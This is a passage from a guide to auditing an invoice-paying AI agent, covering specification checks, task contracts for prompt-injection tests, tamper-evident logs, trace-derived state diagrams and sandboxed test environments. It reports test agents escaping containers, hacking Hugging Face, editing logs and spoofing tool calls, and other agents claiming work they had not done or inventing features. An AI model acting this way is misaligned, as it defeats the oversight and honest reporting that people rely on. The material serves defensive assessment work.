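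Software can catch some errors. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, built a translator that checks whether at least one possible run would satisfy the formula and at least one would break it. About 86% of its formulas passed, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference formula, so more than half passed and still differed in meaning from the reference. Some of these may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, but the check can't separate those from mistakes.

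A checker that applies the wrong rule can report no violations, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance. They recommend testing specifications, putting them under version control and having other people review them. The most direct test is to run each formula on traces already known to be good or bad.

Suppose a language model offers three translations of requirement 3. The assessor tries them on four completed runs, each involving an invoice for €8,000 (invented):

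| What happened after the invoice arrived | Correct result | □(large → ◇approved) | □(large → (¬pay U approved)) | □(large → (¬pay W approved)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approved, then agent paid | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent paid, then manager approved | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Manager refused, and agent never paid | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass |
| Agent paid, and manager never approved | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

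The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and bold marks a wrong result. All three formulas are well formed and give the right result on the first and last runs, probably the ones people would think of first. The first formula accepts a run in which the agent pays in the morning and gets approval in the afternoon. The second would count a manager's refusal as the agent's failure.

The buyer's old payment records can supply good traces, once an accountant has checked them. The assessor can make bad ones by swapping two events, removing an approval or changing an account number. Ideally, someone other than the author of the formula should choose them, since the author is likely to overlook the same cases twice. (Rules learned from the agent's own traces can't replace this test, because they describe what the agent does rather than what it should do.)

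Some traces will expose a fault in the requirement itself. If a supplier splits an €8,000 bill into two €4,000 invoices, the agent can pay both without approval and still meet requirement 3. An accountant would probably call that a bad trace. The formula translates the requirement faithfully, so the assessor needs to change the requirement, perhaps by applying the limit to each purchase order.

### Contracts that define the task

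Later tests will use altered invoices, and an alteration can change the correct answer. Suppose an invoice is due to supplier A, and a tester adds a note telling the agent to pay B. A is still the correct payee, so paying B is a failure. If the tester instead changes the payee in the buyer's trusted record to B, paying B is correct. A careless evaluation could count both payments to B as successful attacks.

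*What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) proposes executable task contracts to prevent this. A contract lists the facts that define the task, the edits a tester may make and what counts as completing it. For an invoice, the contract might protect the amount, the currency and the link to payee A, and let testers edit only the note field. The task is complete when A receives the right amount, through either the main payment route or an approved backup.

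Before the agent runs, a program checks that the altered invoice is well formed, the tester made only permitted edits, the task is unchanged, and the agent can still complete it. An invoice with a hostile note passes all four checks, but one with a changed payee does not, however sensibly the agent responds to the change.

A common shortcut is to accept any altered text that is similar enough to the original. Software turns both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together for similar texts, and measures the distance between them. Shahriyar and colleagues tried four embedding models and set each threshold so that 95% of harmless edits would pass. The thresholds accepted 75–100% of edits that changed the task but rejected 24–45% of valid hostile notes. Adding a note can move the embedding further than replacing the payee's name, even though only the new name changes who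 should get the money.

This affected the security scores. The researchers stored runs by four small language models on 64 test tasks and scored the same runs under different rules. With one similarity threshold, Mistral appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks. On 38 of them, every apparent success for the attacker came from an edit that had changed the task, so valid attacks succeeded on only 26. But the threshold had also excluded many valid notes. With the contract alone, valid attacks succeeded on 48 tasks. Two other models were scored as vulnerable on all 64 tasks using the threshold, with or without the contract, so relying on the threshold alone doesn't always distort the headline result.

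Replaying a saved solution is no substitute for a contract either. In 96 simple cases, the saved steps failed on 32 tasks that the agent could still have completed by an approved backup route, and succeeded on 16 tasks whose definition of success had changed.

Someone still has to write the contract correctly. Shahriyar and colleagues applied three versions of a contract to the same 192 altered tasks, and the versions accepted 64, 80 and 128 of them. The most permissive version did not check who received the payment, report, invitation or access. For the invoice agent, the assessor can start by protecting the facts that the requirements already rely on: the supplier, bank account, amount, currency, invoice number and approval.

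## Collect records that can be trusted

To determine whether the agent paid before the manager approved, an assessor needs an unaltered record of both events. The vendor's harness usually keeps that record, and the vendor benefits if it shows no faults.

### What to record

| Item | For the invoice agent | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The email and PDF exactly as they arrived | A misread invoice looks the same as a forged one |
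| Instructions in force | Everything sent to the model, including stored memory | A fault may come from a note the agent wrote months ago |
| Model version | The dated identifier and settings | Nobody can tell whether a model update changed the behaviour |
| Tool calls | Each request to the bank, with its arguments and the reply | A timeout followed by a second payment may look like one payment |
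| Approvals | The manager's name, what she saw and her answer | Only the agent's word shows that anyone approved |
| End state | The bank statement, ledger and supplier list after the run | Only the agent's last message shows what it did |
| Times | A time for each action, from a clock the agent can't set | The order of approval and payment is uncertain |

Missing times are hard to reconstruct accurately. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR had transcripts with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. It estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by running a date command. When METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds,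 but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could easily reverse the apparent order of an approval and a payment.

The model's written reasoning is also worth keeping, although it is becoming a less complete record, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### What the law and draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. But the article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include, for example, the times of each use and the people who verified a match. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the article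 also doesn't require tampering to be detectable.

The duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the date as 2 August 2028. Under Article 26(6), companies that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide by the company BAUER GROUP.

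Paying suppliers isn't one of the listed high-risk uses, so the invoice vendor probably has none of these duties. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to retain data and give it access to their systems. According to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, this power mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and very large online platforms and search engines. The invoice vendor rents its model, so the power probably doesn't apply to it.

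Standards are still being developed. An ISO/IEC standard will describe common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached its final draft. A European counterpart, CEN/CLC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication in May 2027. Both cover AI systems in general, not agents specifically. For now, a buyer who wants the items in the table has to put them in the contract, along with how long the vendor will keep them.

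### How to make a record hard to alter

An agent that can edit its own log can hide its mistakes, so the recorder should run where the agent has no permission to write. For the invoice agent, the recorder could be a gateway on the buyer's own server that passes each request to the bank and keeps a copy. The agent must have no other route to the bank, or it could make payments that never reach the log.

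In the OpenAI incident, the agents could tamper with part of the recording. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so some tried to edit or delete the log files they could find. This didn't affect the transcripts that METR read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. But some agents broke out of their containers, the isolated spaces where they ran, and took over the process that handled their tool calls. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. The investigators found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler spoofing. In October, METR argued that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure.

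Moving the recorder stops the agent from editing the log, but not the people who run the server. A hash chain makes their edits easier to detect. The recorder computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy rule is enough to show how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the amount paid and keep the last three digits, starting from a hash of 0. Suppose the agent pays €915 on an invoice for €615, and someone at the vendor later edits the log to hide the mistake (invented figures):

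| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Payment after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,840 | 7 × 0 + 1,840 = 1,840 → **840** | €1,840 | **840** |
| 2 | €915 | 7 × 840 + 915 = 6,795 → **795** | €615 | 7 × 840 + 615 = 6,495 → **495** |
| 3 | €75 | 7 × 795 + 75 = 5,640 → **640** | €75 | 7 × 495 + 75 = 3,540 → **540** |

If the vendor changes only the amount, the assessor recalculates the second hash, gets 495 and sees that the log still has 795. A more careful vendor would also recalculate the second and third hashes. The edited log would then be consistent, but it would end in 540 instead of 640. The assessor would notice this only if they had saved the original last hash.

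The toy rule is easy to cheat. If the vendor also changes the third payment to €175, the chain ends in 640 again. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change with SHA-256.

Someone outside the vendor therefore needs to hold a copy of the last hash. At the end of each day, the recorder can send it to a witness, such as the buyer's accountant, who learns nothing about the invoices from it. Large logs usually combine their hashes in a Merkle tree, whose top hash, or root, covers every entry. An assessor can then confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by checking about 20 hashes.

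A witness can expose changes only to entries the recorder has already committed to. The vendor can still edit today's entries before sending today's root, or write false ones from the start. It could also send different roots to different witnesses without being caught, unless the witnesses compare the roots they received.

METR had no such root to check against. OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the board's servers. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. They could have checked if an outsider had held a root from each earlier day.

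Signatures make it harder to insert false entries. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a signed receipt for every tool call, containing an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the arguments and result, and the time. The recorder signs the receipt with a private key, and an assessor can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone must also keep the original arguments and result, because nobody can recover them from their hashes.

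Gupta argues that an agent can't act undetected under this system because every valid tool call must pass through the recorder. That holds only if agents have no other route, and OpenAI's agents found one by running code on a hacked customer's rented server. The paper's measurements are also hard to rely on, because the system detected misbehaviour 12.4% faster than ordinary log monitoring according to its text, but about 45% faster when calculated from its results table.

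Whoever holds the private key can still sign a false receipt. If the vendor holds it, attested hardware can help. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner can't secretly change, and sign a hash of that program. The assessor compares this hash with the hash of the recorder's published code. If they match and the signing key never leaves the enclave, the vendor can't have made up the receipts by hand.

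Even then, an attacker who compromises the enclave or the manufacturer's keys can forge records. Attestation also shows only which code ran, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note, not whether it behaved correctly. If someone fakes the bank's reply before it reaches the recorder, the recorder will sign the fake. (They base their evidence grades, which form part of an audit's rating, on which of these attacks remain possible.)

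The invoice buyer probably doesn't need an enclave. It can run the gateway itself, send the last hash to its accountant each day, and get the payment data from the bank's records, which the vendor can't edit.

### Intact records can still be incomplete

A record can be validly signed and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a verification provider's measurements of its own records, which covered 3,413 public web addresses and 4,734 observations. The provider had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the response. In 74 cases the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most its software would read. The other eight exceeded that limit once decompressed. The provider could correctly hash a truncated page in an enclave, sign the hash and have it witnessed, but the hash would still be evidence about only part of the page.

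The same records show why an assessor should compare hashes rather than file sizes. Between observations, 298 pages changed, but 294 of them stayed the same length, so a length check would have missed those changes. It would also miss the edit from €915 to €615.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it excluded and why. The invoice agent's record might include a statement that the gateway ran without a break in May and recorded every call to the bank and ledger, but not to the mailbox, because the vendor's email tool bypasses the gateway. That record alone would not be enough to conclude that the agent met requirement 7 by leaving the original invoices in the mailbox.

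A scope statement can be wrong, so the assessor should test it against a separate source. METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. In the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, it found the action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. METR concluded that agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because many transcripts had gaps or ended early, it estimated that they recorded a little over 90% of the activity.

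An earlier test had gone much worse. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR sampled the board's messages and found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, but it could trace only three of them to those transcripts. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI then searched for the board's address and provided about 1,200 transcripts, including some from the first set. Without the test, the investigators could have mistaken a minority of the activity for nearly all of it.

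The invoice assessor can do the same by sampling 100 payments from the bank statement and looking in the log for the tool call behind each one. Sampling from the log instead would not reveal missing records, because payments that the recorder missed aren't in it.

### How outsiders read thousands of traces

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents like the one at Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and what in training caused the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full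 investigation could take weeks or months.

The investigation that began the next day was much narrower. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They got the message board's contents and transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and they interviewed nine researchers. They could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the report states that any redactions important to the conclusions were disclosed.

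The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The evidence therefore supports an account of what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but not of why training led them to behave this way.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (pieces of words) long, far more than three people could read. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search the whole set once for each of twelve behaviours, such as deleting messages or deceiving people. The model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then studied the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and the investigators read selected passages.

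The results depended heavily on what the model was asked to find. An early search for deception missed the spoofed tool calls. A later search for tampering found many of them but missed others, including spoofing by the agent that founded the message board. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Looser definitions raised this to about 50%.

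GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries could also mislead. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. Instances of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them deliberately. They checked what they could, but the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and they didn't have time to read much of the output from some searches. They still judged that they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

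The invoice assessor has an easier job because the runs are short. Reading a random sample in full will show what ordinary runs look like. Simple code can then find anything with a fixed form, such as two payments for one invoice number. A language model can look for things that are harder to define, such as text in an invoice that tries to instruct the agent. This model should preferably come from a different company than the agent's model, because the same trick is then less likely to work on both.

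People should read every trace the model flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the model flags 40 of 2,000 traces, and an accountant confirms faults in 25 of them. She then reads 100 of the other 1,960, chosen at random, and finds one with invented figures. That suggests the model missed about 20 faulty traces, nearly as many as it caught, although this estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case.

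The assessor also needs to compare the agent's account with the end state, since agents may report work they haven't done, as some did in the *Agents of Chaos* study. The end state can reveal a false trace too. When one of OpenAI's agents tested the spoofing method on a command that should have created a file, the transcript showed the spoofed output, but the file didn't exist. Assessors can check traces against other organisations' records as well. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matched METR's analysis of the transcripts.

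For each invoice, the assessor can compare the agent's last message, the logged tool calls and the bank statement. If the bank statement shows a payment that isn't in the log, either the recorder missed a call or the agent has another route to the bank. The assessor should find out which before relying on the rest of the log.

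## Reconstruct how the agent behaves from its traces

A single trace shows what the agent did with one invoice. To see how it typically handles invoices, the assessor can condense hundreds of traces into a state diagram, even if the vendor has never drawn one. The diagram has a state for each situation the agent gets into and an arrow, called a transition, for each step from one state to another.

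### A diagram from three runs

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build the diagram in four steps. They start by mapping each message to an activity, a short name for a kind of step, such as the name of the tool the agent called. Suppose the invoice agent has four activities: read the invoice, match it with the purchase order, pay, and record the payment in the ledger. Three runs (invented) look like this:

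- **Run 1:** read, match, pay, record
- **Run 2:** read, match, pay, record
- **Run 3:** read, pay, match, record

The next step is to build a prefix tree, in which runs share a path until they differ. All three runs share the start and "read". Runs 1 and 2 then go through match, pay and record, while run 3 goes through pay, match and record. The tree has eight states, counting the start.

The third step merges all the states that the same activity leads to. The two "pay" states become one, as do the two "match" states and the two "record" states. This leaves five states, the start and one for each activity. Finally, the method drops any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

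| Transition | Times seen | Result of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| start → read | 3 | Kept |
| read → match | 2 | Kept |
| match → pay | 2 | Kept |
| pay → record | 2 | Kept |
| read → pay | 1 | Dropped |
| pay → match | 1 | Dropped |
| match → record | 1 | Dropped |

The last step is meant to remove one-off digressions, but here it removes run 3's unusual order and leaves a straight line from read to record. From this diagram alone, the assessor would never learn that the agent once paid before matching. It is therefore safer to keep the unfiltered diagram as well and open the trace behind each rare transition.

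The unfiltered diagram has the opposite problem of allowing paths that no run took. It has arrows from match to pay and from pay to match, so a reader can follow the path read, match, pay, match, pay, record, which pays the same invoice twice. This path joins pieces of different runs, so it is a possibility to test rather than an observed fault.

Each state also records only the last activity. If the agent sometimes asks a person before paying, the arrow from "ask" to "pay" looks the same whether or not the agent matched the invoice earlier. Rules about order therefore need checking against the full traces.

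The choice of activities also matters, because "pay" covers both paying the right amount to the right supplier and paying the wrong amount to a thief. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that records with the same structure may differ in meaning. The assessor could split "pay" into "pay a listed account" and "pay an unlisted account", but every split leaves fewer observations for each state.

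### What the agent did and what it should do

Even the most common path in the diagram may be wrong, so the assessor has to compare each transition with the requirements. The comparison can also reveal a missing requirement. Requirement 6 tells the agent to hold an invoice that doesn't match the buyer's records. If the invoice in run 3 did match, the run broke none of the eight requirements, even though the agent paid before checking. The buyer probably wants a ninth requirement, that the agent check for a match before paying.

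### Tests on twelve datasets

Cho and colleagues tried the method on twelve public datasets of traces from agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers and phones, or serve customers. They built each diagram from 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. The diagrams had between 7 and 43 states.

The main measure was replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that the diagram can follow before the run makes a transition the diagram lacks. A diagram that follows the first nine steps of a ten-step run scores 0.9. On the traces held back for testing, average fitness was at least 0.997 for every dataset.

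High fitness alone isn't enough, because a diagram that allowed any activity to follow any other would score 1. The researchers therefore also tested the diagrams on sequences that no agent had produced. On the datasets they checked, the diagrams rejected all the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. When the researchers deleted a single activity from a real run, the diagrams rejected only 61% to 98% of the resulting sequences, depending on the dataset. This weakness matters to the invoice buyer, because a run in which the agent skips a check is also missing an activity.

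Fitness also doesn't separate successful runs from failed ones. To predict failures, Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on how unusual each run's transitions were and on what happened in each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. They measured the classifier's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. On nine datasets with usable records of success and failure, AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

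Training such a classifier requires someone to label past runs as successes or failures. The diagram may also improve only slightly on simpler methods. In a like-for-like comparison on SWE-agent, a dataset of coding runs, features from the diagram scored 0.813, while simple counts and statistics from the activity sequences scored 0.793.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. The researchers simulated a monitor that could stop SWE-agent runs early, on average about a third of the way through. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed, but so did 84.3% of all runs, so flagging every run would have been almost as accurate. Payment agents should fail rarely, so false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 invoices go wrong, and an alarm catches nine of them but also flags a tenth of the good runs. The accounts team would get 9 real warnings and 99 false ones. These figures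 are invented, but an AUROC of 0.94 allows them.

Comparing separate diagrams of successful and failed runs may be more informative. For SWE-agent, successful runs used only 9 of the 25 states, while failed runs used all of them. But on τ2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the two diagrams had the same structure and differed only in frequencies. An invoice agent with a handful of tools may be more like the τ2-bench agents, and could easily pay the wrong amount while going through the same states as a successful run.

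### One diagram for four models

The τ2-bench data include runs by four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on identical tasks. A single diagram built from all four models' traces replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000, which is not very surprising because the diagram included transitions from every model. Diagrams built from one model's traces provide a more informative test. They replayed the other models' runs with an average fitness of 0.962 to 0.990, depending on the type of customer service.

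Cho and colleagues conclude that, within these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does. This is plausible because the harness determines much of the order of events. For example, after the agent writes to a customer, the next message must come from the customer. But the experiment changed only the model. Comparing the two influences would also require changing the harness while keeping the model the same, as *HarnessRisk* did in its security tests.

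The models also failed in somewhat different ways. Failure predictors averaged an AUROC of 0.877 on the model whose runs they were trained on and 0.786 on the others. So if the AI company replaces the invoice agent's model, the old diagram may still fit the new traces well even if the failure rate has changed. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

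### ATLAS keeps more of the history

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) also learns from recorded runs but merges states differently. A language model first sorts the agent's actions and their results into categories, combines categories that mean the same thing and labels every step. The Alergia algorithm then merges states only if similar behaviour follows them. In runs 1 and 2 of the invoice example, the agent records the payment after paying, but in run 3 it matches the invoice after paying. Given enough such runs, Alergia could keep two separate "pay" states. The algorithm produces a Markov chain, a diagram with a probability on each transition.

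The researchers applied ATLAS to an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable computers, running it 20 times on each of 12 machines. On one machine, the agent often discovered that it could run any command as an administrator. The diagram showed that it used this to take control immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. The researchers also used the diagrams to guide a smaller model, with software suggesting one step at a time. The model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts, compared with 1 of 60 without help.

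This extra detail requires more data. One diagram had 57 states. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns would provide at most about seven visits per state on average, so some of its probabilities must rest on very few observations. Cho and colleagues found that Alergia produced up to six times as many states as their method, and that Alergia's diagrams were worse for predicting failure on eight of nine datasets. ATLAS also depends on the language model's labels, which text hidden in an invoice could distort. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues still plan to test it outside hacking and to study whether people find the diagrams understandable.

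### How many runs are enough

Cho and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs, N, that an assessor needs to see every transition at least once:

N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p

Here r is the number of transitions in the complete diagram, p is the probability that the rarest one appears in a run, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing at least one.

A transition with probability p is absent from N independent runs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Np). The chance of missing at least one of r such transitions is therefore at most r × e^(−Np). Keeping this bound at or below δ requires N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p. With 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the assessor needs ln(1,020) / 0.01, or about 693 runs.

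This guarantee applies before the method drops transitions seen only once. By the same reasoning, it takes about 920 runs to see each transition in at least two of them.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same mix of tasks. An agent that remembers earlier invoices violates the first assumption, and an assessor who tests only tidy PDFs can't apply the result to crumpled scans. Cho and colleagues estimate that dependence raised the number of runs needed by about 11% on average in their data.

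Choosing p is harder, because nobody knows the probability of a transition that has never appeared. If the invoice agent pays before matching in one run in 1,000, then 693 runs have about a 50% chance of missing it. Lowering p to 0.001 in the formula raises the requirement to nearly 7,000 runs, which still gives no guarantee for rarer transitions.

### Why traces alone cannot reveal the agent's rules

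Traces are positive examples. Each one shows something the agent can do, but none shows that it can't do something else. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that for some sets of possible rules, a learner who sees only positive examples can't reliably identify which rule produced them, however many it sees.

Suppose the invoice agent tries again when the ledger is busy. The harness may limit retries to any number, or it may set no limit. The traces so far show up to three retries. If there is no limit, a learning program that always guesses the highest number seen will never stop changing its answer. A program that eventually settles on "no limit" will be wrong if the limit is ten, and no later trace will contradict that answer.

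Johnson (2004) explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that Gold's theorem applies to every possible learner, whatever its memory or built-in assumptions. The theorem is about a set of possibilities, not the complexity of any one of them. A cleverer algorithm therefore won't help the assessor, but ruling out possibilities will. For example, the vendor can settle when the agent stops retrying by showing the line of source code that stops it after three retries.

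Cho and colleagues avoid Gold's problem by recovering only a diagram of which activities directly followed which in the observed runs, not the process that produced those runs. For a fixed list of activities, only a finite number of such diagrams exist.

Gold also considered a learner with an informant, who tells the learner whether a given sequence is possible. According to the abstract of his paper in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an informant makes some very rich classes of languages learnable. Without one, a learner can't learn even the regular languages, which are those that a finite state diagram can describe.

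### Learning by questioning the system

Dana Angluin's L∗ algorithm, published in 1987, gets the missing information through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the system accepts a particular sequence. The algorithm treats two sequences as leading to the same state if every continuation it has tried gives the same results after both. Once it has a complete diagram, it makes an equivalence query to check whether the diagram is right. The reply is either yes or a counterexample, which the algorithm uses to improve the diagram.

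*A Verified Implementation of the L∗-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) contains a computer-checked proof that L∗ always finishes if the answers are consistent with some regular language and the counterexamples are genuine. If the equivalence queries also get truthful answers, L∗ produces the smallest correct diagram. Researchers have used diagrams learned this way to find security flaws in software for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

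Agents seldom give such consistent answers. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues explain in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (2023) that standard learners can't handle the same input producing different outputs. The usual remedy is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* (2022) saves time by repeating queries only when answers differ, on the assumption that lost or delayed messages are rare.

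A majority vote makes sense if the variation is noise on the connection, but an agent's variation is part of its behaviour. Suppose the invoice agent receives the same invoice 20 times and in two of those runs pays before matching it (invented figures). A majority vote would record that the agent matches first and discard the two runs the buyer most needs to know about. *L∗-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes a method that suits agents better because it learns the probability of each outcome, though estimating probabilities takes many runs.

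*Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) points out that no general method can answer equivalence queries for a system that testers see only from outside. In practice, testers use many membership queries instead, so they can't guarantee that the final diagram is correct.

An assessor can still borrow the idea of choosing the next test based on what is missing from the diagram. Suppose only 3 of 700 recorded runs include a bank timeout (these figures are also invented). Forcing a timeout in 20 test runs, each starting from the same saved memory, would probably reveal more about duplicate payments than another 700 ordinary invoices. The assessor should keep every outcome, including any that occur only once.

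## Build a test environment and check that the tests measure the right thing

The assessor can't make the buyer's real bank time out, so they need a test environment to check whether the invoice agent pays twice after a timeout. The environment contains copies of the mailbox, bank, ledger and supplier list, so a wrong payment costs nothing.

### Copy the systems the agent uses

The agent should run on an isolated machine whose network settings let it reach only a short list of services. The harness has to call the rented model, so the machine can't be fully offline, but every other service on the list can be a copy. If the agent runs only on the vendor's servers, the vendor has to connect a test version to the assessor's copies.

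The test machine should hold nothing worth stealing, because isolation can fail. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly escaped their test environment first, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The machine's credentials should work only with the fake services, and the assessor should search the configuration files for a forgotten token to the real bank.

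A fake bank is a program that accepts the same requests as the real one but only changes numbers in a table. It has to copy the real bank's faults too, especially lost confirmations, which can lead the agent to pay twice. A fake bank that always answers promptly would hide that risk. A crude copy can also cause errors that the agent wouldn't make with the real bank. For example, the agent may pay twice only because the assessor left out the real bank's function for checking whether a payment went through.

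After each run, the assessor restores the mailbox, ledger, balances, supplier list and the agent's memory. If the ledger still shows the payment from the last run, the next run of the same invoice tests how the agent handles duplicates. The assessor also resets the clock, because otherwise an invoice that was due the next day in the first run will be overdue by the fiftieth.

More realistic environments exist, but they cost more or can do harm:

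| Environment | Good for | Can miss | Cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake mailbox, bank and ledger | Thousands of runs, including forced faults | Quirks of the real bank that nobody copied | Programming time |
| Real mailbox, with a gateway that holds back payments | Invoices as they really arrive | What the agent does after a payment succeeds | The agent could still email a supplier or delete a message |
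| Real bank account holding €50, with no overdraft | The bank's real replies and delays | Large payments and most faults | Up to €50 |

The fake services are suitable for nearly all of the invoice agent's runs. A few real one-cent payments between the buyer's own accounts can then show whether the fake bank responds like the real one.

### Take the tasks from the buyer's own work

There is little official guidance on how to write test tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, doesn't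 cover how to build an evaluation. For agent-specific questions, such as how to configure the isolated environment, it refers readers to NIST's draft and other guides.

No public benchmark matches one company's invoices, so the assessor can draw a random sample from last year's. Suppose the sample has 200 invoices (the figures here and in the next paragraph are invented). It will show how the agent handles ordinary work, but a case that occurs once in 2,000 invoices has only about a 10% chance of appearing in it. The assessor therefore writes a second set of rare or costly cases, with several for each requirement, such as a supplier with a new bank account, a bill just above €5,000 when the manager is away, or a second copy of a paid invoice. Some of these cases should require the agent to stop and ask.

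The ordinary and rare tasks need separate scores. If the agent fails 2 of 200 ordinary tasks and 20 of 100 rare ones, pooling them gives a failure rate of 7.3%, which is not the rate for either set. If rare cases make up 1% of the buyer's real invoices, the expected failure rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 1.2%. The buyer may still care more about the 20%, since it could lose the most in the rare cases.

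The tasks should also stay private, because a vendor that has seen them can tune the agent to them, perhaps without meaning to. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that grades models on exclusive test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The buyer of an invoice agent can't keep its tasks quite as secret if the agent runs on the vendor's servers, because each task passes through those servers on its first run. But the buyer can hold back a third of the tasks for later versions of the agent, and the contract can forbid the vendor and the AI company to train on the rest.

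### Two outside tests from early 2025

In the two cases below, outsiders tested agents on tasks from their own work. Both cases are too old for a buyer to judge current agents by the scores.

Devin is a programming agent from Cognition, which had promoted it with a demonstration video and a benchmark score. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe 20 tasks that their team at Answer.AI, an AI research company, gave it. They counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results, and found no pattern that would have let them predict which tasks would succeed.

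One task turned out to be impossible because the hosting service didn't support putting several applications into a single deployment. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that didn't exist. Devin also produced a colour theme for a web page that seemed to work, but the colours came from the default theme. The team found this out when someone tried to change them.

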